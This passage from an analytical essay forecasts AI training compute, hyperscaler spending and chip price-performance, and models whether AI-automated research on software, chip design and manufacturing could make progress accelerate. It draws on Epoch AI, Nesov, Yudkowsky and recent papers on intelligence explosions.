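| 2024 | 100,000 H100 chips | $4–5 billion | 10^20 | 3 × 10^26 |
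| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips | $22–28 billion | 1.1 × 10^21 | 4 × 10^27 |
| 2028 | On trend | $140 billion | 1.5 × 10^22 | 5 × 10^28 |
| 2030 | On trend | $770 billion | | |

The estimates of the models' compute assume that developers achieve 40% of the chips' top speed for three and a half months. Nesov puts the growth in the chips' combined speed from 2022 to 2026 at 160-fold, or 3.55-fold a year. The number of chips rose about 19-fold and the speed of each chip about eightfold. Since a Blackwell chip consists of two dies, the number of dies rose about 38-fold and the speed of each die only fourfold, so most of the increase came from buying more silicon.

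The cost of a system rose 2.35-fold a year between 2024 and 2026. Nesov thought a $140 billion system in 2028 was "borderline plausible" but a $770 billion system in 2030 probably wasn't, unless AI had become far more valuable by then. If developers stop at $140 billion, the compute in each new system grows only as fast as price-performance improves. He put that at 1.4-fold a year, based on Epoch AI's trend and his own comparison of system prices. An H100 system cost about $45,000 for each 10^15 FLOP per second and a Blackwell system about $22,000 two years later, a 1.42-fold improvement a year.

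From 2022 to 2028, combined speed would grow about 2,000-fold. At 1.4-fold a year, another 2,000-fold gain would take about 23 years (ln 2,000 / ln 1.4), until around 2050. At the more recent price-performance figure of 1.49-fold a year, it would take 19 years.

The first part of the projection has held up well. According to Epoch AI, the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. But Nesov's estimate of what companies can afford already looks too low. He wrote that the largest could spend about $80 billion a year, and Amazon expects to spend $220 billion in 2026. If spending does level off, it may do so later and at a higher level than he assumed, but compute would then grow at the same slower rate he projected.

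### Could growth settle at 1.55-fold instead?

The commenter who proposed the factory breakdown expected a milder slowdown. They guessed that once shares stopped rising, chip output would grow 1.3-fold a year and computing per unit area 1.2-fold, for a total of 1.56-fold. Nesov got 1.54-fold by assuming that spending would grow 1.1-fold a year and keeping price-performance growth at 1.4-fold. Both considered about 1.55-fold plausible, and at that rate the next 2,000-fold gain would take 17 years.

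Nesov based his estimate of future spending on what happened after the dot-com boom. The largest telecoms projects of around 2000 cost $19–26 billion in 2025 money, and 25 years later the biggest technology companies could spend three to four times as much in a year. If the same happened after an AI boom, a company in 2050 could afford a training system costing about $840 billion, six times the 2028 figure. He expected an uneven path, with many AI companies going bankrupt in the early 2030s and spending then growing faster from a lower base.

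Growth of 1.3-fold a year in chip output looks high, because over 17 years it would mean 86 times as much silicon for AI. Some of that silicon could be diverted from phones and computers, but AI companies will probably have taken most of what is available there before the slowdown begins. The commenter accepted that 1.2-fold was also plausible, which would lower the combined rate to 1.44-fold a year, close to Nesov's original rate.

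If competition removed Nvidia's profit margin, the one-off saving could soften the slowdown. The cost of a whole training system would fall by about 60% on the highest estimate and by 25% on a lower one. At growth of 1.4-fold a year, the larger saving is worth about 2.7 years of progress and the smaller is worth less than one year.

The other gain comes from longer training runs. Epoch AI estimates the longest sensible run with a simple model of opportunity cost. A developer who wants a model by a certain date can start the run earlier, but then has to use older chips, older algorithms and a smaller budget. If these together improve at a continuous rate g, a run of length T achieves an amount proportional to

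T × e^(−gT),

which is largest when T = 1/g. Suppose algorithms get three times as efficient every year. While compute grows 3.55-fold, g is ln(3 × 3.55), or 2.37, and the best length is about five months. If compute grows only 1.4-fold, g falls to 1.44 and the best length rises to more than eight months. Developers would get about 1.65 times as much compute from the same chips, which is worth another year and a half.

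### If chip research levels off too

Another reader questioned whether price-performance would keep improving. If spending on chips stops rising, Nvidia and its suppliers will probably stop increasing their research budgets, and the reader thought gains in hardware efficiency would then drop to "near zero".

The formula for flat research effort, derived earlier, gives a less drastic answer. Solved for time, it is

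t = (A^β − 1) / (βg₀),

where A is the total gain and g₀ the initial growth rate. For a 2,000-fold gain that starts at 1.4-fold a year, g₀ is 0.336. With a β of 0.2, the value for transistor counts, 2,000^0.2 is 4.57 and t is 3.57 / 0.067, or about 53 years. With *GATE*'s β of 0.077, it is about 31 years.

| After spending levels off | Years to the next 2,000-fold gain |
|---|---|
| Spending still grows slowly (1.55× a year in total) | 17 |
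| Price-performance keeps growing 1.49× a year | 19 |
| Price-performance keeps growing 1.4× a year | 23 |
| It starts at 1.4× and fades, with β = 0.077 | 31 |
| It starts at 1.4× and fades, with β = 0.2 | 53 |

The commenter was right that flat chip spending would make the slowdown worse, but overestimated how quickly. Over the 23 years in which Nesov expects a 2,000-fold gain, flat research effort would still produce a gain of about 400-fold with the lower β and 100-fold with the higher one.

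Research effort might keep rising for a while after chip sales level off. Research budgets have grown much more slowly than sales during the AI boom, so companies could keep raising them for years to catch up. Nesov also pointed out that advances in chipmaking take so long that the results of the current boom have yet to appear. But a constant budget pays for fewer researchers as wages rise. If effort fell by 2% a year and β is 0.2, progress would stop short of the second 2,000-fold gain.

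### When might spending stop rising?

It hasn't yet. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*. They expect to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year. Most analysts call these companies and a few others hyperscalers, after the size of their data centres. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows what Wall Street expects next:

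| Year | Capital spending | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $154 billion | −3% |
| 2024 | $241 billion | +56% |
| 2025 | $416 billion | +73% |
| 2026 | $777 billion | +87% |
| 2027 | about $1.1 trillion | +42% |
| 2028 | about $1.2 trillion | +9% |
| 2029 | about $1.1 trillion | −8% |
| 2030 | about $1.2 trillion | +9% |

These forecasts match Nesov's scenario, with spending roughly flat from 2027. But analysts have been far too cautious about this boom. The Next Web (2026) reported that their average forecast for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July. iTiger's *The AI Spending Boom is Outrunning Wall Street Estimates* finds that analysts have raised their forecasts for 2027 by an average of 183%, compared with a typical revision of 33% over the past decade. The forecasts may be flat after 2027 mainly because the companies haven't announced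 their plans any further ahead.

There are better reasons to expect a slowdown, and the most immediate is that hyperscalers may run short of cash to invest. Their capital spending has grown about 70% a year and the cash from their operations only 23%, so Epoch AI projected that spending would exceed operating cash around the third quarter of 2026. Amazon invested $7.6 billion more than its operations brought in over the year to June 2026, according to CFO Dive. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) forecasts that all six of the largest spenders will invest more than their operations bring in during 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until 2029.

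The companies can borrow the difference for as long as lenders are willing. Fortune (2026) reports that JPMorgan expects AI-related debt financing to reach $4.1 trillion. But the investment bank Jefferies found in November that interest rates on corporate bonds had risen noticeably relative to safer debt, according to 金融界's *杰富瑞：四大科技巨头2027年资本开支一致预期达1.04万亿美元* (2026). Jefferies strategist Christopher Wood thinks the spending race may peak in 2026 or at least pause. S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) sees less risk, because the companies remain very profitable and the boom doesn't yet depend on debt as the dot-com boom did. It says such booms reverse when the return on the next investment no longer exceeds the cost of financing it.

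Supply constraints also limit growth. Microsoft cut its planned 2026 spending by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering data-centre capacity, and investors told S&P Global that they worry about power supplies, grid connections and construction times. The commenter on Nesov's essay says the supply of memory and chip packaging also limits how quickly AI can take over TSMC's spare capacity. These shortages mainly delay growth rather than end it, since high prices encourage suppliers to expand.

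Delays can still have a large effect if they get longer as projects grow. Epoch AI estimated how long a developer has to wait at each level of investment:

| Compute investment | What it requires | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About half a year |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | A very large data centre and a power plant | 2–3 years |
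| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | About 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new leading-edge chip factory | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute therefore adds about a year to the lead time. Investors expand in steps and wait to see whether each one pays off before committing more, so longer lead times slow growth. OpenAI's computing hardware was worth about $15 billion in 2025, and its value was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030, but Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay this until around 2035.

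This slowdown has not appeared so far. OpenAI's president said the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Investors have evidently been willing to fund the next expansion before the last one has earned back its cost. Epoch AI also acknowledged that the slowdown could be smaller than it estimated. Its estimate covers all of a developer's hardware, so training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if developers used more of their chips for training.

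After spending levels off, installed compute will keep growing quickly for a few years. Suppose the capacity that companies add each year has been growing 2.5-fold annually. Once spending stops rising, additions grow only as fast as price-performance, at 1.49-fold a year. If companies retire no chips, total capacity still grows 1.9-fold in the first year and 1.7-fold in the second. Its growth rate approaches 1.5-fold a year only after about five years.

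### The case for growth until 2030

*AI in 2030* looked at investment, data, power and chip supply, and found no clear obstacle to training compute growing four- to fivefold a year until 2030. The largest models would then use about 10^29 FLOP, roughly 1,000 times as much as those of 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment that many governments support, also considers growth until about 2030 feasible.

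This conflicts with Nesov's projection less than it seems. Nesov projects that a single model will be trained with 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 2028 on a $140 billion system. Epoch AI projects one trained with twice that by 2030 on a system that costs about $200 billion. A company could afford the larger system even if the industry's total spending stayed at $1.1–1.2 trillion a year, since it would cost about a sixth of one year's total.

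Supplying the chips would be harder. *AI in 2030* estimates that a frontier training run uses about 2.5% of the world's installed AI compute while it is running, and that this total grows 2.3-fold a year. If training compute grows fourfold a year for five years and runs don't get longer, one run would need 2.5% × (4/2.3)⁵, or 40% of the world's AI compute. At fivefold growth it would need about 120%, which is impossible. The total has grown faster recently, roughly tripling in 2025. If it kept tripling every year, one run's share in 2030 would be between 11% and 32%, but spending would have to keep rising too.

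*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* makes a similar calculation for whole companies. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start from 20% and grow a third faster than the industry as a whole, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, they can't grow much faster than the industry, so keeping up fourfold growth would require the industry's spending to more than double every year.

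AI investment was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. If price-performance keeps improving 1.49-fold a year, fourfold annual growth in compute requires spending to rise 2.7-fold a year. At that rate, spending of $1 trillion in 2027 would reach almost a fifth of today's world output by 2030. That could happen only if AI were already making the economy grow much faster. Fast growth in the largest training runs therefore looks likely until about 2028 and possible until 2030, but very hard to sustain after that.

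### Earlier predictions of a slowdown

Several people have predicted this slowdown before. Epoch AI noted in 2022 that Carey had argued in 2018, and Lohn and Musser in 2022, that training compute couldn't outgrow Moore's law by such a wide margin for many more years. In *AI and Compute* (2022), written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn and Musser said the slowdown "may have already begun" because of the cost of training, the limited supply of AI chips and the difficulty of coordinating so many processors.

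In 2018, OpenAI researchers estimated that compute for the largest models was doubling every 3.4 months, or growing more than elevenfold a year. *AI and Compute* calculated that, at this rate, a single model at the end of 2025 would need every data-centre GPU in the world for three years. The paper's criticism of the trend was right, as growth fell well below that rate. But compute still grew four- to fivefold a year, because companies spent far more on chips and manufacturers supplied them.

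Constantin's forecast was the most specific and the most clearly wrong. She argued in 2023 that memory, which had become only 30 times faster in 20 years, would limit training. She estimated that compute could grow at most threefold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040 without more than doubling the time spent moving data. The trend at the time implied 631-fold growth by 2030. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2022, and the largest run in Epoch AI's records has since used about 5 × 10^26, or 25 times as much.

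The limit depended on an assumption in one of Constantin's footnotes, that the number of examples a model processes before each update stays constant. Developers can increase that number, or split a model across more chips, each of which brings its own memory. Memory also improved much faster, more than sixfold from the H100 to Rubin. Constantin mentioned that better algorithms could loosen the limit tenfold, in which case compute might grow 100- to 1,000-fold by 2030, and that alternative still looks reasonable.

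Brian Chau (2023) argued that most improvements in AI hardware had been one-off gains, such as writing efficient low-level code for common operations, and that the easy ones were gone. He concluded that AI progress was "slowing down or close to slowing down" and put the chance of human-level general AI by 2043 below 5%. Such gains do run out, but new ones replaced them, such as shorter number formats. Chau also thought that cost would soon limit companies, and quoted an estimate of $30 billion to train a model with ten trillion parameters. The four largest spenders now invest that much in about two weeks. Capabilities have also moved well beyond those of 2023. GPT-4 did barely better than guessing on a set of PhD-level science questions, but by late 2024 OpenAI's o1 did about as well as people with PhDs.

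These forecasters all underestimated how much companies would spend. A simple extrapolation did better. Hyperscalers' capital spending has quadrupled since the release of GPT-4, as Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) had projected. But the extrapolation's success is limited evidence about the next few years. In 2022, AI investment could grow tenfold and still be a small part of the economy, whereas another tenfold rise from $1 trillion would take it to almost a tenth of world output.

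### What slower growth would mean for AI capability

Constantin cites a 2020 OpenAI result that each tenfold increase in compute lowers a language model's loss, a measure of its errors in predicting text, by about 11%. Developers get that improvement every 1.8 years if compute grows 3.55-fold a year, but only every 6.8 years if it grows 1.4-fold a year.

Better algorithms would offset part of the slowdown. Suppose again that they triple the effectiveness of compute every year. Effective compute then grows 10.7-fold a year while compute grows 3.55-fold, and 4.2-fold a year once compute growth falls to 1.4-fold. Measured in doublings per year, compute growth slows to 27% of its former rate, while effective compute growth slows only to 61%.

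That calculation is probably too generous, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms. *AI in 2030* cites some evidence that algorithmic progress depends on growing compute. If algorithmic progress also slowed to half as many doublings a year, a 1.73-fold annual gain, the combined pace would fall to 37% of what it had been. One commenter on Nesov's essay guessed that algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve even if developers stopped adding compute and staff altogether. The commenter expected a sharp slowdown in compute by 2029 to become obvious in AI progress only around 2031 or 2032.

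Nesov gives another reason why the second 2,000-fold gain might be worth less than the first. Larger models need more text to train on. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters used for each word fragment, or token, and D the number of tokens. If the best ratio is r tokens per parameter, then

D = √(r × compute / 6).

For some efficient designs, which use only a small part of the model for each token, Nesov puts r, the ideal number of training tokens per active parameter, at 240. The ideal amount of data would then be about 400 trillion tokens for a model trained with 4 × 10^27 FLOP and about 1,400 trillion for one trained with 5 × 10^28. Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, held roughly 240 trillion tokens before filtering. Another 2,000-fold increase in compute would raise the ideal amount of data about 45-fold. Developers can repeat text several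 times with little loss, but not hundreds of times.

They can also train on data that models generate, such as solutions to mathematical problems that a computer can check. *AI in 2030* predicts that this will prevent a data shortage. Nesov was less sure in 2025, because there was little public evidence that such training created new abilities instead of bringing out those a model already had.

Training the largest models is only one use of compute. Between 2025 and 2026, the capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI, so each unit of compute could do about 1.8 times as much of this work. Even if the largest training runs stopped growing, AI could keep getting cheaper and more widely used. Epoch AI sees no reason to expect progress to stall in 2029, since companies with a fixed amount of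 compute can still do research and train new models.

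## Whether AI can supply the missing research effort

The number of human researchers has to stop growing eventually, but AI systems could take over some of their work. A company can run as many copies of an AI system as its chips allow, and better chips let it run more copies on the same budget. If those copies could develop still better chips, each improvement in chips would increase the research effort available for the next one.

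### Researchers who run on their own chips

In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) worked through an extreme version of this idea in reply to a reader who thought that Moore's law already fed on itself, because chip engineers use computers. He proposed imagining how much Intel's progress would change if its engineers had computers from ten years earlier or ten years in the future. He guessed that the older computers would lengthen the doubling time from 18 months to 19, and that the future ones would shorten it to 17. A commenter objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on 1998 hardware. Yudkowsky replied that Intel would link many old machines together, though he admitted that he had never worked there.

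He then supposed that the engineers were software running on the chips they made, so that they would think twice as fast each time the chips doubled in speed. If every doubling takes 18 months of the engineers' own time, the first takes 18 calendar months, the second takes nine, and the third takes four and a half. The infinite series adds up to 36 months.

Yudkowsky's equation describes the continuous version. If y is the time the engineers experience and t is calendar time, then

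dy/dt = e^y, which gives y = −ln(C − t).

This goes to infinity when t reaches the constant C. Chips from six doublings ahead would speed up these engineers' progress by a factor of 64, whereas he expected ten years of improvements in computers to save Intel's human engineers about a month per doubling.

Yudkowsky called the scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic". It assumes that the engineers' hands, instruments and factories speed up along with their minds, and that physical limits don't interfere. He wanted only to show the difference between engineers using computers and engineers running on them. According to Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published a similar model in 1985, before Yudkowsky's essay. In that model, the first doubling takes two years and speed becomes infinite after four.

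### When the loop speeds up

Yudkowsky's engineers find every doubling equally hard. Real ones find each harder than the last, which the growth formula takes into account:

g = α × R^λ × A^(−β).

Suppose AI does all the research and the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to the technology, so that R = cA, where c is a constant. Then

g = α × c^λ × A^(λ−β).

As A rises, growth speeds up if λ/β is above one, stays steady if it equals one, and slows if it is below one. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, derive the same condition for AI software.

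Chip research seems to pass this test easily, because its ratio is about five and the loop needs only slightly more than one.

With λ at 1 and β at 0.2, each doubling of the technology makes growth 2^0.8, or 1.74, times as fast. If the first doubling takes 24 months, the next three take 14, 8 and 4.6 months, and the series ends in under five years. *GATE* uses a λ of 0.4 and a β of 0.077, which gives nearly the same ratio of λ to β, but each doubling makes growth only 1.25 times as fast and the series takes about ten years. The ratio therefore determines whether the loop speeds up, and the difference between λ and β determines how quickly.

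A ratio of five is partly misleading here because it comes from research spending. Chan and colleagues note that spending buys equipment as well as labour, so adding researchers alone should bring a smaller return. The calculation also assumes that AI can do every part of the work and that its results reach the next generation of AI researchers immediately.

### Software, chip design and chip manufacture

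AI can speed up its own development by improving software, chip designs or chip manufacturing. These loops take very different amounts of time.

| What AI improves | What one round of the loop requires | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Experiments on existing chips, sometimes a new training run | Days to months |
| Chip designs for an existing node | Design, checking, test chips and production | About 2 years between Nvidia's generations |
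| Manufacturing technology | A new process, new machines and perhaps a new factory | 2–3 years per node, 4–5 years for a new factory |

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) compares AI self-improvement to the first nuclear reactor. In 1942, each neutron in Enrico Fermi's reactor led on average to 1.0006 new ones, so the reaction grew. But about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products, and without them the average would have been below one. The reaction therefore doubled only every two minutes. If the prompt neutrons alone had reached 1.0006, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI that improves its own software is closer to this faster reaction, since it can use each improvement to make further ones without waiting for a new chip factory.

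For software, Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of λ/β between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research, far below the figure for chips. Yet the feedback loop in software could run before the one in chips. They calculate that software progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation, because software efficiency already doubles every four and a half months.

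Even the software loop may not sustain itself. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that AI has to improve both the share of research tasks it can do and the amount of work it gets from each unit of compute. If only the first improves, companies spread a fixed amount of compute over more tasks. If only the second improves, the tasks that still need humans limit progress. Each has its own version of λ/β, and both must exceed one for the loop to sustain itself. Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for the range of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency. Both exceeded one in 49% of his simulations, but he says the data is too poor to treat this figure as a probability.

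Tadepalli assumes a fixed number of chips because he doesn't expect new hardware to arrive soon enough to matter. Over a longer period, cheaper chips would let companies run more AI researchers for the same money, which would help where his estimate is weakest.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which progress in one field helps research in others, and greater wealth pays for more research. In the model, explosive growth depends on these two kinds of feedback together outweighing diminishing returns. In a simple simulation, AI takes over all software research but only 5% of the work in other fields, and growth still becomes infinite within six years.

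### What a delay prevents

Ord shows that no feedback loop can reach infinity in a finite time if each round takes at least some fixed minimum, because only a finite number of rounds fit into any finite period and each adds a finite amount. The length of a round, which he calls the generation time, would have to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite period, as it does in Yudkowsky's series of 18, 9 and 4.5 months. Nobody expects the time needed to develop a manufacturing process to shrink towards zero, so this rules out a literal singularity through chips.

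Growth could still be extremely fast if the number of AI researchers rose in proportion to chip quality but new chips reached them only every three years. With λ at one, β at 0.2 and an initial doubling time of two years, chips would be 2.6 times as good after three years, 16 times after six and about 3,400 times after nine. If quality kept doubling every two years, chips would be 23 times as good after nine years.

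The third round makes this implausible. It would fit nearly eight doublings into three years, so engineers would have to develop and test several generations of technology almost at once. They can't, because much of the work for one generation depends on results from the one before.

imec's roadmap, which adds about 27% to logic density per node and doubles it in about seven years, gives a sense of the pace this would take. If AI halved the time per node, density would double every three and a half years, still far short of Moore's law. With steps of this size, a two-year doubling would need a new node every eight months. A wafer usually spends three months or more in an advanced factory, which leaves time for two complete trials in a row. Engineers can test single steps more quickly, and AI might find bigger improvements for each node, but it would have to do one or the other on a large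 scale.

### Millions of researchers, the same test wafers

Computing power to run AI systems that do research is unlikely to be the main shortage. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match human experts, OpenAI alone could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers (with a range of 2 million to 200 million), if the systems cost no more to run than today's models. By comparison, the world's chip research budget for 2023 would have paid for about 660,000 people.

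Whether 20 million researchers could do much with the industry's existing laboratories depends on how well labour can replace equipment. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, study the same problem in AI research, where the equipment is the compute used for experiments. They combine compute K and labour L into one measure of effort:

F = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

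Here γ sets the weight of compute. The important number is σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. The same algebra works for chips if K stands for machines and test wafers. When K is fixed and the number of AI researchers grows with the technology, the condition for acceleration becomes:

| Elasticity | Condition | Chip research, with λ = 1 and β = 0.2 |
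|---|---|---|
| σ above 1: labour can replace equipment | λ > β | Speeds up |
| σ equal to 1 | (1 − γ) × λ > β | Speeds up if labour's weight is above 20% |
| σ below 1: the scarcer input sets the pace | β < 0 | Does not speed up |

If σ is below one, a high λ/β does not help. For example, if σ is 0.5 and both inputs have equal weight, ten times as many researchers with the same equipment raise research effort only 1.8-fold, and an unlimited number would only double it. A doubling equals about ten years of growth in research effort at the chip industry's old pace, after which effort is flat again and progress fades.

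Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies bought so much of it that its share of their costs rose. If a unit of compute is always equally useful for research, this implies a σ of 2.58, meaning that compute and labour replace each other easily. But the models that researchers want to test have also grown. When Whitfill and Wu instead counted how many near-full-size experiments the companies could run with their compute, they estimated σ at −0.10, which is not statistically different from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers would achieve nothing without more experiments.

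The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, and the estimates of research compute assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training.

Manufacturing research looks more like the second version. Engineers have to test a new node on wafers made with the newest machines, and those wafers get more expensive with each generation. Engineers can learn some things from older wafers and simulations, so σ is probably not zero, but thinking alone seems unlikely to replace most of the experiments. Chip design is closer to the first version, because designers can check nearly everything in software before the factory makes anything.

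The bottleneck would ease if companies bought more equipment. Davidson and colleagues include this effect in their model, where higher output pays for more research. *GATE* also lets investment expand computing capacity, but makes rapid expansion expensive.

### How many researchers can work at once

Copies of AI researchers also hinder each other's work. A λ below one accounts for this, but the growth formula still puts no limit on the speed of progress, so it implies that a company with enough researchers could develop a new node in a day.

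Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that adding research effort speeds up progress only to the extent that the work can be done in parallel. For example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. In his model, useful effort is the smaller of the research effort available and the amount that current methods can split into parallel tasks and recombine. An accurate simulator of the factory would raise the second quantity by letting engineers test many changes at once.

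Growth after automation then depends on how quickly such methods improve. If they keep pace with the number of researchers, the usual result holds. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than the technology itself, growth still explodes, but later. If they improve just fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate. Trammell says hardly anyone has studied which case applies. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem and measuring when extra agents stop helping.

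AIs doing research should be easier to coordinate than people in some respects, because a new copy can start with everything the others know. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell thinks a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

This is a good reason to distrust the figure of five for very large increases in effort. The figure comes from decades of slow growth in research effort, so it is weak evidence about a workforce that grows tenfold in a year.

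### What AI already does in chip work

AI already helps develop chips, mostly with work that engineers do on computers. Most published reports of savings come from companies that sell the tools or use them in their own products.

Chip layout is the best-known case. Chan and colleagues mention Google DeepMind's AlphaChip, which arranges the large blocks of a chip. Its developers reported in *Nature* in 2021 that it took less than six hours to produce layouts at least comparable to those that took engineers months. In 2024 Google said that the wires in the blocks AlphaChip laid out for its latest TPU were about 6% shorter than in its engineers' layouts. Igor Markov, who wrote about loose and tight limits, disputes the research and argues that older methods do better. He works for Synopsys, which sells competing design software, so both sides have an interest in the outcome.

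Chip design teams spend much of their time on verification, which means checking a design for errors before manufacture. When Synopsys launched its AI tools in 2023, it quoted the Japanese chipmaker Renesas as reporting productivity gains of up to 30% on this work. Typical gains are probably smaller, since this is one customer's best result, published by the company selling the tools.

Before a factory can print a chip, computers must adjust the patterns on the masks to allow for the way light blurs them. Nvidia said in 2023 that its cuLitho software could process a mask overnight instead of in two weeks, and TSMC began putting it into production in 2024. Most of the gain comes from moving the calculation to GPUs. Nvidia, which sells those GPUs, says that adding generative AI doubles the speed again.

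Keren Kanarik and colleagues at Lam Research, which makes etching machines, published the most informative test, on process development, in *Nature* in 2023. They compared how well engineers and algorithms could find the right settings for etching a hole, and charged both a realistic price for every simulated experiment. Algorithms working alone rarely beat the best engineer. When an expert engineer made the early choices and an algorithm took over near the end, the cost fell by half. The experiments were simulated, and the test covered only one of the hundreds of steps in a real process.

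These results are also older than today's AI agents. At Anthropic, according to Chan and colleagues, the share of approved code that AI wrote rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI did with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. Engineers write chip designs as code too, so design and verification will probably see some of the same gains. Manufacturing has less to gain, because so much of its work is physical:

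| Stage of a new node | What AI can speed up | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a transistor | Simulating materials and shapes | Making and measuring test devices |
| Tuning the process | Choosing which experiment to run next | Running wafers through the machines |
| Preparing masks | Correcting the patterns | Writing and inspecting the masks |
| Reducing defects | Finding likely causes in factory data | Making enough wafers to see rare faults |
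| Testing reliability | Predicting which parts will fail | Ageing tests, which commonly last 1,000 hours |
| Starting production | Planning and scheduling | Building factories and machines |

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones finds that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of tasks it does, how productive it is at them and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress. Suppose 40% of the time needed to develop a new node goes into computer work and 60% into waiting for machines and wafers. If AI did the computer work instantly, development would be only 1 / 0.6, or 1.67, times as fast. To speed it up further, AI would have to reduce the number of experiments, or robots would have to do the physical work faster.

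### How much help Moore's law would need

AI could keep chips improving without causing an explosion if it replaced the growth in human research effort, which was about 7% a year while transistor counts doubled every two years. To restore the old pace for density, a doubling every 2.7 years, research effort would have to grow by about 10% a year if β is 0.4, as the rough estimate for the years since 2014 suggests.

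By this measure, modest savings are worth having. Halving the cost of a task is like doubling the effort spent on it, and the industry took ten years to double its research effort. If Lam's result held for real experiments and this kind of tuning made up a tenth of all chip research, the saving would be 5% of the total, or about nine months of growth at the old pace. A 30% gain across all chip research would be worth nearly four years. AI would have to bring new savings of this size year after year, and the table above suggests they will be much easier to find in design than in manufacturing.

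Design also has a limit, because many of its past gains could be made only once, and faster research would use up the remaining ones sooner. AI could find new design ideas, but the historical ratio of five can't show how many there are.

For manufacturing, cheap AI labour might help most by freeing money for experiments. If salaries make up half of a research budget and AI does the same work for almost nothing, a company can spend twice as much on machines and test wafers. That could keep progress going at the old pace for about another decade, even if labour and equipment cannot replace each other. But a company can move its salary budget into equipment only once, and after that it would again need larger budgets, cheaper experiments or better simulations to keep research effort growing.
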